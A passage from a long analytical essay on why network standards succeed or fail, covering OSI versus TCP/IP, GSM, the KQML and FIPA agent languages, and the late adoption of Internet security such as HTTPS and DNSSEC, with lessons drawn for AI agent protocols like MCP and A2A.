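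Even a translation that preserves every operation can change what an agent does. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave six models the same set of actions in two forms, as MCP tools and as commands, with the same software carrying out the actions in both cases. The agent's behaviour differed in some consequential way in 94.3 per cent of 2,004 pairs of runs. One model, Qwen3-14B, scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands on household tasks, but did slightly better with MCP on a shopping task.

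Several of these models were small, and the strongest current models may be less sensitive to the form of their tools. Still, the result means q can be below one even when nothing is lost in the messages, so a developer who switches an agent to another protocol needs to test it again.

### A few shared standards instead of one suite

Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, reject both a single compulsory protocol and translation between many. They argue that translators break as protocols change and give attackers another target. The number of translators also grows quickly with the number of protocols. If each pair had its own two-way translator, ten protocols would need 45.

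They propose a "Web of Agents" that relies on what the web already has:

| Need | Proposed solution |
|---|---|
| Sending messages | Ordinary web requests over HTTP |
| Knowing what another agent expects | A document in any format, which the agent's language model reads |
| Remembering a conversation | Web sessions for the short term and databases for the long term |
| Finding agents | Web addresses, a short description at a standard location, and search engines |

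This requires much less work from developers than a full protocol suite. But the second row leaves the hard part to the model instead of the standard. If the document is unclear about whether a price includes tax, two agents can both follow the proposal and still disagree about the amount owed.

Sharma and colleagues cite OSI's defeat as evidence against imposing a single protocol. OSI's history does support the case against imposing one, but nearly everyone still ended up using a single suite, TCP/IP, and the web standards they want to reuse depend on it. Agent protocols could vary under their proposal because the layers beneath them are already standardized.

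### Identity and permission

Translation is hardest when the recipient has to trust the result. Suppose a traveller signs a permission for an agent to spend up to £200 on a train to Leeds on Tuesday. The railway uses another protocol, which can only record whether an agent may buy tickets. A translator can either drop the limits, which gives the agent more power than the traveller intended, or refuse the request.

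Even if the protocols matched better, translating a permission would still invalidate the traveller's digital signature, which covers the exact text the traveller signed. The translator could sign the new version itself, but then the railway would have only the translator's word for what the traveller had agreed to. Even an AI model that translated the permission perfectly might be unable to prove to the railway that the traveller had given it.

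The command line has a related weakness. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) describes access to it as all or nothing, while MCP allows separate permissions for each tool and user. In practice an administrator can restrict a command-line account, but a successful command doesn't by itself show a service which person authorised the action.

*AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies recognition and auditing across protocols as a remaining gap. Marro and Torr suggest signed permission documents that list what an agent may do, how often, and on whose authority. Software would check each action against the document before allowing it. A translator could then convert the rest of the request and pass the permission through unchanged, much as X.25 carried IP datagrams. But the railway would still have to read the document and accept the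 signature, so both sides would need a common standard for permissions even if they used different protocols for everything else.

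## Competing explanations of OSI's defeat, tested on an earlier agent standard

Gateways eased the competition between OSI and TCP/IP, but TCP/IP still won, and participants still disagree about why. Most of their explanations sound right in hindsight, but an explanation can help predict what will happen to agent protocols only if it could have turned out to be false. So the table states the main explanations as claims and draws a prediction from each.

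| Explanation | Claim about OSI | Prediction for agent protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Slow committees | OSI would have won if its committees had finished sooner | Protocols from official bodies will lose to those that small teams publish quickly |
| Complexity | OSI had too many protocols and options | MCP and A2A will lose users if they keep adding features |
| Bad timing | The committees wrote OSI at the wrong stage of the technology | Standards written while agents are changing fast will need replacing |
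| Head start | The suite with more users would have won whatever its quality | MCP will keep its lead over later and better rivals |
| Price | OSI's documents and software cost too much | A free protocol will beat one that costs money |
| American public money | TCP/IP won because US agencies paid for it | The protocol with the most generous early backer will win |
| Obstruction | Organisations that stood to lose from OSI spoiled it from inside | Companies will join standards groups in order to weaken them |

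Several of these explanations could be true together, but they lead to different advice. Someone who blames the committees would keep ISO out of agent standards, while someone who credits TCP/IP's head start would think it hardly matters who writes the specification.

### Slow committees, complexity and bad timing

Landweber blames the committees most directly, writing that OSI "essentially collapsed as a result of its cumbersome processes". The years each ISO standard took and the five transport classes the committees produced are good evidence for this view.

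But the IETF has since become slow too. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that the average Internet specification took 469 days from first draft to publication in 2001 and 1,170 days in 2020. That is over three years, nearly as slow as ISO, yet no rival has displaced the IETF's protocols. Delay seems to hurt a standards body trying to catch up much more than one already ahead.

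On complexity, Dave Crocker wrote in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* that OSI took "the union of everyone's wish list", while the Internet took the intersection. An X.400 mail address, for example, had to name the company that carried the mail, so some people's business cards listed several very long addresses that differed only in the carrier's name.

Suppliers could have avoided much of this complexity. *OSI: a critique*, a page on the University of Cambridge's computer science website, argues that TP4 over CLNP could be almost exactly as efficient as TCP/IP, and that some implementations were. John Day thinks companies should have implemented only those two protocols, merged the top three layers into one and ignored everything from the CCITT. In *Quantifying OSI* (Day, 2026), he recalls his frustration that companies tried to build all of OSI. But his advice would have worked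 only if nearly every supplier had chosen the same subset, which the groups writing profiles had already failed to arrange.

OSI's size was more tolerable where one industry could choose the protocols at both ends of a connection. Jerry Foley, who chaired the American OSI committee for about 12 years, told Charles Severance in a 1997 interview, *OSI Retrospect and Prospect*, that the North American power industry would put the full OSI protocol set into 8 million electricity meters. A meter only has to communicate with its own utility, so it doesn't matter which protocols everyone else uses.

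The best-known account of OSI's timing comes from Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks*, which lists four faults: bad timing, bad technology, bad implementations and bad politics. The passage, reposted online as *A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols* (2014), explains the bad timing with David Clark's theory of the "apocalypse of the two elephants". The elephants are the burst of research on a new subject and the corporate investment that follows.

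Standards have to be written after people understand the subject well enough but before companies invest in something else. If that gap is too short, the people writing the standards run out of time. Tanenbaum thinks this happened to OSI. Suppliers had cautiously begun selling TCP/IP to universities and did not want to support a second protocol suite, so each waited for the others to offer OSI first.

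This theory fits too easily, because OSI can count as either early or late and nobody can locate the gap until it has closed. ISO's own data communications subcommittee thought the subject immature in 1977, and by 1989 OSI's supporters were asking whether it was too late.

Foley thought people made too much of OSI's lateness. He pointed out that a group of suppliers had connected full OSI implementations at a demonstration in 1984, when the Internet had only about a thousand hosts. But the demonstration did not show that OSI products were ready for customers. Crocker, replying in the same discussion as Day, recalled a running joke that OSI would be ready "in two years". He heard a speaker in 1990 acknowledge the joke and then promise OSI for 1992.

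### The head start, price and public money

The model of the two suites shows that a lead can beat quality, but not that this happened with TCP/IP and OSI. In their 2003 conference paper *The Battle Between Standards*, Maathuis and Smit tried to find out whether it did. They took up a challenge from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who accept that history affects which technology people use but deny that markets get stuck with a worse technology when buyers know of a better one they could have instead.

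To test this, Maathuis and Smit collected expert opinions of both suites, mainly from trade magazines of the late 1980s. In 1988 one reviewer wrote that TCP/IP's programs for mail, file transfer and remote login were years behind OSI's, but others complained about OSI's options, its price and the shortage of products. Maathuis and Smit concluded that most judgements favoured TCP/IP, so buyers had not chosen a product they knew to be worse.

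Maathuis and Smit partly admit a weakness in this test. Liebowitz and Margolis compare two products as if they had the same number of users, but reviewers did not make that adjustment. In 1989 the head of a European Unix network said that TCP/IP was the only open suite anyone could use then, which is a judgement of quality but also a description of TCP/IP's head start.

Maathuis and Smit also point to networks that abandoned protocols they had already installed. The ARPANET did so in 1983, and SURFnet, the Dutch university network, added a TCP/IP backbone to its X.25 one in 1992. The ARPANET is a poor example because ARPA gave its users no choice. SURFnet's users wanted to reach the American Internet, which was much larger than their own network, so their move fits the head-start explanation quite well. The move was also a technical improvement, as SURFnet measured IP as nearly five times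 faster when it ran directly over the lines than over X.25.

TCP/IP's small share of the corporate market is harder to reconcile with the head-start explanation. According to figures that Maathuis and Smit quote, TCP/IP products carried 15 per cent of the traffic on multinational companies' networks in 1989, and OSI products carried 2 per cent. The estimates for 1991 were 18 and 4 per cent. More than three quarters of the traffic used something else, so neither suite had the largest installed base, and TCP/IP led only among suites that no single company controlled.

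One explanation for OSI's defeat is that it was expensive, and plenty of people attest to the expense. Carl Malamud, who wrote books about networks, advised magazine readers in 1990 to bring a chequebook if they wanted OSI's documents, and he recalled in 2026 that he had spent thousands of dollars on them. Yet Berkeley's 1990 release of Unix included free software for TP4 and CLNP alongside TCP/IP, and OSI still did not catch on. Free software probably mattered most while it was creating TCP/IP's lead, and could do much less for a suite that was already behind.

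The argument that American public money explains OSI's defeat rests on the support ARPA and the NSF gave TCP/IP throughout the 1980s. But Landweber, who stresses that support, also says the rest of the world wasted billions of dollars in the contest. If he is even roughly right, OSI did not lose for lack of money. JANET's experience suggests that how governments spent the money mattered more.

### Obstruction from inside

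Day attributes OSI's defeat to enemies on its own committees. He says the telephone administrations feared the transport layer even more than datagrams. They hoped to make money from "value-added services in the network", such as France's Minitel, which let people look up information on a terminal at home. A transport protocol would connect any two computers directly, so any company could offer such services over the administrations' lines.

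Day says that opponents of a transport protocol, unable to keep one out of OSI, tried to "option it to death". He says TP0 and TP1 were for two CCITT study groups, TP2 was for the British, and TP3 was for the Germans, for reasons he never understood. He thinks TP4 was the only class anyone needed. ISO had no way to remove an option that a faction supported, so that was left to the market.

Brian Carpenter, a former advocate of OSI, largely agrees with Day about the telephone administrations in their exchange. They charged for long-distance calls by distance and duration, and X.25 let them keep doing so. But Carpenter thinks IBM's behaviour depended on which part of the company one dealt with. Its American staff wanted to preserve SNA, while IBM France tried to please everybody, and the company also had a "TCP/IP underground". Foley also blamed manufacturers, saying OSI harmed their proprietary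 interests too much for them to support it fully.

All three men had worked for or promoted OSI, and blaming its failure on sabotage reflects better on OSI than blaming bad design. IBM's conduct is also ambiguous. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell 2013), the print version of the IEEE Spectrum article, lists IBM among the companies that had invested heavily in OSI by the mid-1980s.

The biggest problem for Day's theory is that the telephone carriers also opposed TCP/IP, and it won anyway. Carpenter worked at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose official policy in 1985 was to move to OSI. In a 2021 mailing-list discussion, *A paper*, he recalled that CERN changed its policy a few years later because its suppliers supported TCP/IP much more widely, despite "tremendous pressure" from European Commission officials and the carriers. The carriers could damage OSI because the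 committees' rules gave them a vote on it, which they did not have on TCP/IP. Obstruction therefore explains OSI's defeat only in combination with those rules.

### GSM, a committee standard that won

GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, is the best counterexample to the idea that committees doomed OSI. Europe's telephone administrations set up a group to design GSM in 1982, and the first commercial network opened in Finland in 1991, which was slow even by ISO's standards. The specification ran to thousands of pages, and many manufacturers had to pay for patents. Still, GSM had more than a billion users by 2004.

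Three differences from OSI probably explain most of this. The group tested rival radio systems in Paris in 1986 before it chose a design, so it had seen prototypes work. The telephone administrations wanted GSM because it would bring them new customers. In 1987, operators from 13 countries promised to open networks by 1991. Governments controlled the radio frequencies and reserved some for the new system.

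GSM did not have to overcome a head start either. Its first customer could call anyone with an ordinary phone, because exchanges already connected GSM to the telephone network. In the model with gateways, q was close to one for voice calls from the first day, an advantage OSI's first users did not have.

### The Internet engineers' own list

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), written on behalf of the IAB, compared several winners and losers on seven factors that might help a protocol get started. The table gives its ratings for four protocols. IPX was the software company Novell's rival to IP, and WAP was an early way to put web pages on mobile phones. The ratings for multicast, the one-to-many feature that Partridge defended in 1992, are for its use between different organisations' networks.

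| Factor | IP | IPX | Multicast | WAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits exceed costs | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Useful before everyone has it | No | No | Poor | Poor |
| Freely available code | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No legal or financial restrictions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Open specification | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Open process for maintaining it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Good technical design | Fair | Arguably better | Debatable | No |
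| Result | Won | Lost | Failed | Failed |

They concluded that a protocol succeeds mainly by meeting a real need and being useful before everyone else has adopted it. If rival protocols are otherwise comparable, the one with open specifications and code wins. Technical quality was usually not a main reason for early success. They name OSI as one of IP's competitors and think IP won because ARPA paid for Berkeley's software, which supports both the price and the public money explanations.

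They rated IP as useless until others adopted it, which seems harsh, since a company could use TCP/IP just to connect its own offices. That probably gave TCP/IP an advantage over X.400, OSI's mail standard, which did little for a company until its correspondents had it too.

Multicast shows that running code is not enough for a protocol to be widely adopted. It had free code, an open specification and the IETF's open process, but every router on the path had to support it before a stream could cross several organisations' networks. Network operators would have borne much of the cost, while most of the benefit went to the applications. Most application developers instead sent each receiver a separate copy, which was less efficient but didn't require anyone else's cooperation.

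Thaler and Aboba illustrated their factors with the same cases they drew them from, so those cases are not an independent test of the factors. Two statistical studies cover more protocols. Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin (2015), in *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?*, found that compatibility with older versions was vital for extensions and new versions, but not for new protocols. McQuistin and colleagues found that specifications did better if they built on existing work and stated clearly what they required. Both studies covered only Internet specifications, so neither can be used to compare the IETF with ISO.

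### The agent languages of the 1990s

Researchers tried to standardise communication between software agents long before language models existed. In the early 1990s, an ARPA-funded programme produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit formed in Switzerland in 1996, published a successor in 1997. Both languages drew on the philosophical theory that to speak is to perform an action, such as promising or asking.

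Each message therefore has a type that gives its purpose, separate from its content. KQML had about forty types, including `ask-one` and `tell`. Research groups added and dropped types as they liked, so programs from different groups often could not communicate. FIPA settled on 22 types and defined them much more strictly. Here a weather agent tells a travel agent that it is raining in Leeds:

```
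(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name weather)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name travel))
  :content "((raining leeds))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology uk-weather)
```

The `language` line names the notation used for the content. The `ontology` line names a vocabulary in which programmers have defined `raining` and `leeds`. Both agents need this vocabulary in advance.

FIPA defined `inform` by what the two agents believe. Call the weather agent i, the travel agent j and the statement about rain φ. Agent i may send the message only if

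B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

B_i φ means that i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif_j φ means that j thinks one of them is more likely. So the weather agent must believe that it is raining, and must not believe that the travel agent already has an opinion about whether it is. The intended effect is B_j φ, which means that the travel agent also comes to believe that it is raining, although the agent is free not to.

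Similarly, the sender of a `request` wants the receiver to do something, must believe that the receiver can do it, and must not believe that the receiver already intends to.

### Why nobody could test for compliance

Suppose the weather agent sends the message even though its database records a dry day in Leeds. It has broken FIPA's rule, but the message looks exactly like one from an agent that follows the rule. To detect the violation, an inspector would need to see inside the program and decide which part of the code counts as a belief. A supplier might refuse to show its code, and a short program that copies numbers from a thermometer may have nothing that anyone would call a belief.

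Michael Wooldridge, a British computer scientist, made this objection in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998). The same year, the American researcher Munindar Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. An `inform` message would commit the sender to the truth of its content, and anyone with a record of the messages could check whether the sender had kept that commitment.

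An outside tester could not test FIPA's rules about belief at all, whereas OSI's testers could run a sample of the possible tests. A magazine article that Maathuis and Smit quote put the total number of possible tests for one transport protocol at 100 million.

In practice this did less damage than one might expect, because most programmers ignored the formal definitions and treated `inform` as a label. In the early 2000s, a partly European-funded project called Agentcities connected dozens of FIPA systems in different countries, and they were able to exchange messages.

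### Which explanation fits FIPA?

FIPA revised its specifications in 2000 and approved about 25 of them as full standards in 2002. In 2005 it became a standards committee of the IEEE Computer Society, and its activity then declined. Telecom Italia, Nortel and BT had all written software for building FIPA agents. Telecom Italia's software, JADE, was free and became popular in universities. But FIPA's language never became a common way for companies' systems to communicate.

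Most of the explanations for OSI's defeat do not explain FIPA's failure well. FIPA published its first specifications within about a year, so it was not slow. Its documents and the best-known software were free. Public money had paid for KQML and helped pay for Agentcities. Telephone companies, which Day blames for OSI's defeat, were among FIPA's keenest supporters. KQML had a head start over FIPA but gained little from it. Complexity explains FIPA's failure better, but KQML was much looser and also failed.

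The simplest explanation is that there were few agents to connect. A company in 2000 had websites, databases and ordering systems, which ordinary web interfaces could link, but hardly any programs that could choose which other programs to ask for help. Sharma and colleagues note that earlier research on groups of agents concentrated on pre-programmed ones with static rules. Such agents could do little with a message their programmers had not foreseen, whereas a language model can read an unfamiliar tool's description and work out how to use it.

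KQML and FIPA offered common languages for more than a decade and useful agents did not follow, which is evidence against the view that agents were rare because they had no good common language. Useful agents arrived when language models became good enough to choose tools, which happened before MCP existed. MCP then spread within months, as one would expect if the lack of agents had been the main obstacle to adopting a standard.

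This explanation does not account for why developers did not go back to FIPA's standards when agents finally arrived, even though the standards were finished and free. The design probably did matter here. FIPA had written for programs that reasoned in formal logic about each other's beliefs, while developers in 2024 wanted a model to be able to do things like look at a calendar. In MCP, a client calls a tool and gets back a result or an error, and anyone watching the messages can check that. FIPA's long head start did not help because it had so few users left. Bad timing also fits, since FIPA wrote its standard decades before the investment came, but timing alone does not explain what was missing.

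### Which explanations survive

The table sets the explanations against the three main cases, and adds the need for the product.

| Explanation | OSI loses to TCP/IP | GSM wins | KQML and FIPA fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow committees | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Complexity | Fits in part | Does not fit | Fits FIPA better than KQML |
| Bad timing | Fits, but hard to test | Fits, but hard to test | Fits, as too early |
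| Head start | Fits | Little bearing | Little bearing |
| Price | Fits until about 1990 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Public money | Fits in part | Little bearing | Does not fit |
| Obstruction | Fits, together with ISO's rules | Fits, as the incumbents wanted GSM | No clear sign of it |
| Real need for the product | Both suites met one | Fits | Fits |

A protocol seems to succeed only if enough people want what it does. When they do, and rival protocols are open to everyone, an early lead in users best explains which one wins. Free software and public money helped TCP/IP mainly by creating that lead, while obstruction and slow committees gave the lead time to grow. GSM didn't need an early lead because its phones could reach the old network.

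These cases are much better for ruling out explanations than for proving them. GSM alone refutes the claim that slow committees always lose, and FIPA alone refutes the claim that free software always wins. But with seven explanations and only a handful of cases, which differ in many ways, nobody can say how much each cause contributed to OSI's defeat. The order suggested here, need first and then the lead, fits the cases best, but two or three more cases could change it.

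If this explanation is right, MCP and A2A face different dangers. MCP has clearly met a need, so its prospects depend mostly on keeping its lead. A2A's danger may be closer to FIPA's than to OSI's. Few companies yet seem to have agents that need to work with other companies' agents, and until more do, free code and a long list of supporters will not help A2A much. Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before judging a protocol, and A2A is less than two years old, so it is too early to call it a failure.

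## Why Internet security came late

Security hardly features in the arguments over why OSI lost, although OSI was the safer suite as specified. ISO published a security architecture for it in February 1989, and the X.509 certificates that web browsers check today began as an OSI standard. TCP/IP had gone into general use in 1983 with no encryption and no reliable way to confirm who had sent a message, and fixing these gaps took decades. Buyers never had much of a choice, though, because OSI's security existed mostly in specifications rather than in working products.

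### What each suite offered

ITU's *Security Architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT Applications* (1991), the CCITT's version of ISO's text, describes five kinds of security service. The table compares them with what most TCP/IP sites had around 1990.

| OSI security service | What it does | Usual TCP/IP equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Confirms who is at the other end, or who sent the data | A password sent as plain text, or trust in the sender's address |
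| Access control | Stops people using things without permission | Left to each computer |
| Confidentiality | Keeps the data secret | None |
| Integrity | Detects changed, inserted or repeated data | A simple sum that catches accidents but not deliberate changes |
| Non-repudiation | Stops either party from denying that it sent or received something | None |

The architecture also specifies which layers may provide each service. But it treats all five services as optional, and by its own terms it is neither an implementation specification nor a basis for judging whether a product conforms. A supplier could therefore sell OSI software that met the standards but had no security.

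### Why TCP/IP left security out

In the 1970s, most people on the network were researchers who knew or knew of each other. Bucknall and colleagues describe a closed community that thought strong security was impractical and undesirable, because it would get in the way of sharing information.

The cryptographic tools were also poor. Cerf and Kahn published their design in 1974, two years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two parties with no prior arrangement could agree on a secret key. Until then, two computers could encrypt their messages only if someone had delivered a key to both in advance or if both used a trusted central server.

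Encryption was still slow in the late 1980s. Steven Bellovin's *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989) cites a program that took 2.3 milliseconds to encrypt one number on a computer running a million instructions a second. If each number filled one eight-byte block, the computer could have encrypted only about 3,500 bytes a second, even if it did nothing else.

The Defense Department, which paid for TCP/IP, was the customer most able to demand security in the protocols, but it protected its networks in other ways. Bellovin reports that the lines between switches on the military's network all used encryption, even for unclassified traffic. Cerf has also said that he worked with the National Security Agency (NSA) on a secure version of the Internet but could not share it with his colleagues because the technology was classified.

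### The worm and Bellovin's paper

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It disabled an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the Internet. The worm got in through a bug in a program that reported who was logged on, through a debugging feature in the mail software, and by guessing passwords. It also spread between machines that accepted each other's commands without a password.

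Most of these were faults in particular programs, and administrators could repair their own machines within days. Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, was interested in faults that would remain even if every programmer followed the specifications perfectly. He had mostly finished his paper before the worm appeared. His main example was an attack that Morris had described a few years earlier.

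When two computers open a TCP connection, each picks a starting number for counting its data, and the other has to repeat that number back. Suppose a server accepts commands from a trusted machine because it recognises that machine's address. An attacker elsewhere could do the following:

1. Open an ordinary connection to the server and note the starting number it picks.
2. Flood the trusted machine with connection requests so that it cannot respond.
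3. Send the server a new connection request that gives the trusted machine's address as the sender.
4. Work out the server's next starting number. The server sends this to the trusted machine, so the attacker never sees it, but Berkeley's software increased the number by a fixed amount every second and for every connection.
5. Repeat the predicted number back to the server, followed by a command. The server runs the command as if it had come from the trusted machine.

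TCP's specification called for a counter that changed much faster than Berkeley's. Bellovin calculated that following the specification would not help much. An attacker who could time the connection to within 10 milliseconds would have about 2,500 numbers to try. At five seconds a try, the attack would probably succeed in about two hours and almost certainly within a day.

The practice of trusting a machine because of its address came from Berkeley's remote-login programs, as Bellovin acknowledged in 2004 in *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*. No Internet standard called for it, but many manufacturers had copied the programs. The free software that gave TCP/IP its lead therefore also spread one of its worst security practices.

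The warnings had little immediate effect. Cornell's inquiry into the worm concluded that scholars should not have to build "walls as high as the sky". Few people paid attention to the attack on starting numbers until the mid-1990s, when the hacker Kevin Mitnick used it to break into the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher.

Each computer's owner could correct the starting numbers without waiting for anyone else, much as sites had adopted Jacobson's fix for congestion. Adding encryption or proof of identity is harder because both ends of a connection have to change. Bellovin wrote in 2004 that bugs come and go, but flaws in a protocol are very hard to fix without losing compatibility with the systems already in use.

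### Did the safer suite lose?

The claim that Internet security came late depends on OSI's security having been available to buy. OSI's security architecture was itself a late addition. It appeared five years after the reference model and covered matters the model had left out. Later events suggest that hardly anyone could have bought a secure OSI network.

In 1990 the most advanced work was the NSA's Secure Data Network System. It included SP4, a protocol that encrypted data and protected it against tampering at OSI's transport layer. A NIST report from that year describes laboratory prototypes of SP4 and says they would form the basis of future improvements to GOSIP, the US government's OSI profile. NIST's guide for GOSIP users also lists the system among future protocols and services.

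The second version of GOSIP, in 1991, required suppliers to support OSI's datagram protocol, but they had to support the security field in its header only if the purchasing agency asked for it.

By June 1994 suppliers had been meeting for more than a decade at the OSI implementers' workshop that NIST hosted. The security chapter in OIW's *Stable Implementation Agreements for Open Systems Interconnection Protocols* (1994) shows how far they had got:

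| Subject | What suppliers had agreed |
|---|---|
| Security in the lower layers | Nothing under the heading |
| Security for directories | Nothing under the heading |
| Creating and distributing keys | No recommendation |
| Proving identity when two programs connect | A detailed method, which could use a plain-text password |
| Using that method for network management | Optional |
| The hash function that X.509 suggested for detecting altered messages | Discouraged, because researchers had found it insecure |

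The chapter also warned suppliers that American export controls might apply to products with cryptography. Such controls would have been a problem for a suite meant for worldwide use, although they affected TCP/IP products too.

ISO/IEC (1995) finally published a security protocol for OSI's network layer the same year the American government stopped requiring agencies to buy OSI products.

Suppliers may have built something even though the heading was empty. The workshop dealt with mail security in a separate chapter, and the US military later used X.400 mail with encryption for its own messages. But outside such closed systems, customers had very little choice of security that worked between different suppliers' products.

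So OSI had a better security plan than TCP/IP but provided little more protection. We can learn little from the contest about whether buyers will give up convenience for safety, because almost none of them had to choose. It does show that an optional feature cannot help a protocol win if no products implement it.

Some of the work carried over to TCP/IP. Bellovin identifies SP3, another protocol from the NSA project, as the ancestor of IPsec, which encrypts IP datagrams. The ITU still lists the 1991 architecture as in force.

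### Why nobody wants to go first

Adding security to a working network is different from choosing between two networks. A site that does nothing can still reach everyone, so the insecure version always has the bigger network. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, analysed when sites would adopt security anyway. In a simplified version of their model, a site adopts a feature when

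p + e·n ≥ c

Here p is what the site gains from the feature even if nobody else has it, e is the extra gain from each other site that has it, n is the number of those sites, and c is the cost. The feature starts to spread on its own once

n ≥ (c − p) / e

Suppose a site gains p = 1 from adopting alone, plus e = 0.01 for each other site that adopts, and adoption costs c = 4. No site adopts until 300 others have, because 1 + 0.01 × 300 = 4. If all 1,000 sites adopt, each gains 1 + 0.01 × 999 = 10.99 at a cost of 4, for a total net gain of 6,990. If they all wait for each other, they gain nothing. If the cost falls below 1, the first site adopts alone and the rest follow.

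Ozment and Schechter replace e·n with a curve, assuming that early adopters add more than later ones. This changes the number of sites needed but not the basic problem. Both versions also assume that all sites gain equally, but a bank gains more from security than someone who posts holiday photographs.

They discuss several ways to get past the threshold. In the simplified model, these work as follows:

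| Method | Effect in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make everyone adopt | Adds a penalty for refusing | A law with fines |
| Make some sites adopt | Raises n directly | A rule for government agencies |
| Bundle the feature with something people want | Raises p | Security built into a new version of a product |
| Design it to be useful inside one organisation | Raises p | Fax machines, which companies first bought to link their own offices |
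| Get a group to adopt together | Raises n in one step | An agreement among banks |
| Pay for the software | Lowers c | Government grants for free programs |

A rule that forces some sites to adopt will lead the rest to follow only if it covers enough sites. If a government forces 200 sites to adopt, the next site gains 1 + 0.01 × 200 = 3, which is still less than 4, so adoption stops. If it forces 300, the gain reaches 4 and all the other sites adopt too.

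Proof of identity has the additional problem that checking signatures does very little good until the recipient can find out who signs their mail. Suppose Bob installs software that checks signatures on email, and then receives an unsigned message from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, the message is a forgery and Bob should delete it, but it may well be genuine if she has never installed the software. Bob cannot tell which, so he has to accept unsigned mail from everyone, including forgers, or lose touch with most of the people he knows.

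The Secure Shell protocol (SSH) avoided nearly all of this. It replaced insecure remote login programs, including Berkeley's. Most people log in to machines run by their own organisation, so a company that switched got almost the full benefit immediately, whatever other companies did. The new command worked much like the old ones. SSH also stored each server's key after the first connection and used it to determine whether to expect proof of identity the next time. In the model, p was greater than c from the start.

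### HTTPS: from a browser feature to a standard

The web's basic protocol, HTTP, sends pages as readable text, so anyone on the route can read or change them. This made online shopping risky. Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, designed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) to protect web connections and built it into its products. The company also sold software for running websites, so it had a commercial reason to pay for the work.

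When a browser opens a secure page, the site sends it an X.509 certificate, in which a company the browser trusts confirms that a particular key belongs to that site's name. The browser checks the certificate, and the two computers agree on a secret key to encrypt the rest of their traffic.

SSL began as one company's feature and became a standard later. The IETF took it over, renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS) and published it in 1999. A specification for HTTPS, which is HTTP carried over TLS, followed in 2000. This was nearly the reverse of OSI's approach, in which the standard came before the products.

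But HTTPS adoption then stalled for about fifteen years. Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use it, and banks had their own reasons to, but most other sites did not adopt it. Ozment and Schechter found fewer than 300,000 certificates in use in 2006, when there were 40 million .com domains alone. The card companies' rule had covered too few sites to lead others to adopt HTTPS. As late as 2017, half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default.

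Price only partly explains why websites were slow to adopt certificates. In 2006 a certificate cost from $20 to almost $1,000, and $20 was not much even for a small business. The site owner also had to generate a key, prove control of the domain name, install the certificate correctly and remember to renew it. This work brought little benefit, because visitors rarely noticed whether a page was secure.

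Three changes then came within a few years of each other:

- **Free certificates.** Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, issues them at no charge. Its software can also install and renew them automatically, so it cut the labour as well as the price.
- **Browser warnings.** Browsers had long shown a padlock on secure pages and nothing on the rest. They began to label plain HTTP pages as insecure, and in July 2018 Google's Chrome did so for all of them.
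- **A federal order.** In 2015 the US government told its agencies to support HTTPS on all their public websites by the end of 2016.

The warnings add a term to the formula. Let w be what a site loses by staying insecure, such as visitors who leave when they see the label. The site now adopts when p + e·n + w ≥ c. With p = 1 and c = 4, a warning worth 3 is enough by itself to make the first site adopt. A warning worth 1.5 is also enough if the cost falls to 2.5, which is closer to what happened.

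Google's figures for Chrome show HTTPS rising from less than half of page loads in 2015 to at least 95 per cent by about 2020. Because the three changes overlapped, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The federal order probably had the smallest direct effect, since government sites are a tiny part of the web. Half of the popular sites still used plain HTTP more than a year after free certificates became available, so the warnings probably mattered a good deal.

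Unlike the other retrofits, HTTPS could protect all of a site's visitors on the day the site switched, because Netscape and its competitors had built SSL into their browsers early on.

### DNSSEC, route certification and IPv6

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as example.com into an IP address. Someone who can forge its replies can send people to the wrong computer. DNSSEC, which the IETF published in 2005, lets the owner of a name sign its directory entries. A user's computer starts with a key it already trusts for the top of the directory. It uses that key to check the key for .com, then uses the .com key to check the key for example.com, and finally uses the example.com key to check the signature on the address.

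Ozment and Schechter expected grants for free software, a rule for federal agencies and useful add-ons to be enough for "widespread adoption" of DNSSEC, though they did not know how quickly it would come. Most of this happened. The US government paid for software and in 2008 ordered its agencies to sign their domain names. But Bucknall and colleagues report that adoption is still below 10 per cent, more than twenty years after the standard appeared.

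No group had much incentive to adopt signatures. Signing a name helps only people whose software checks signatures, and that software helps only with names that have been signed. Ozment and Schechter compare this to video recorders and rental shops, which also depended on each other. The companies that run the large directories faced up to three times as much traffic for "no obvious immediate benefits", as one engineer working on the standard put it.

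The success of HTTPS probably slowed the adoption of DNSSEC further. If a forged DNS reply sends a browser to a false copy of a bank's website, the copy cannot normally show a valid certificate for the bank's name, so the browser warns the user. Once most sites had this protection, DNSSEC offered less additional security.

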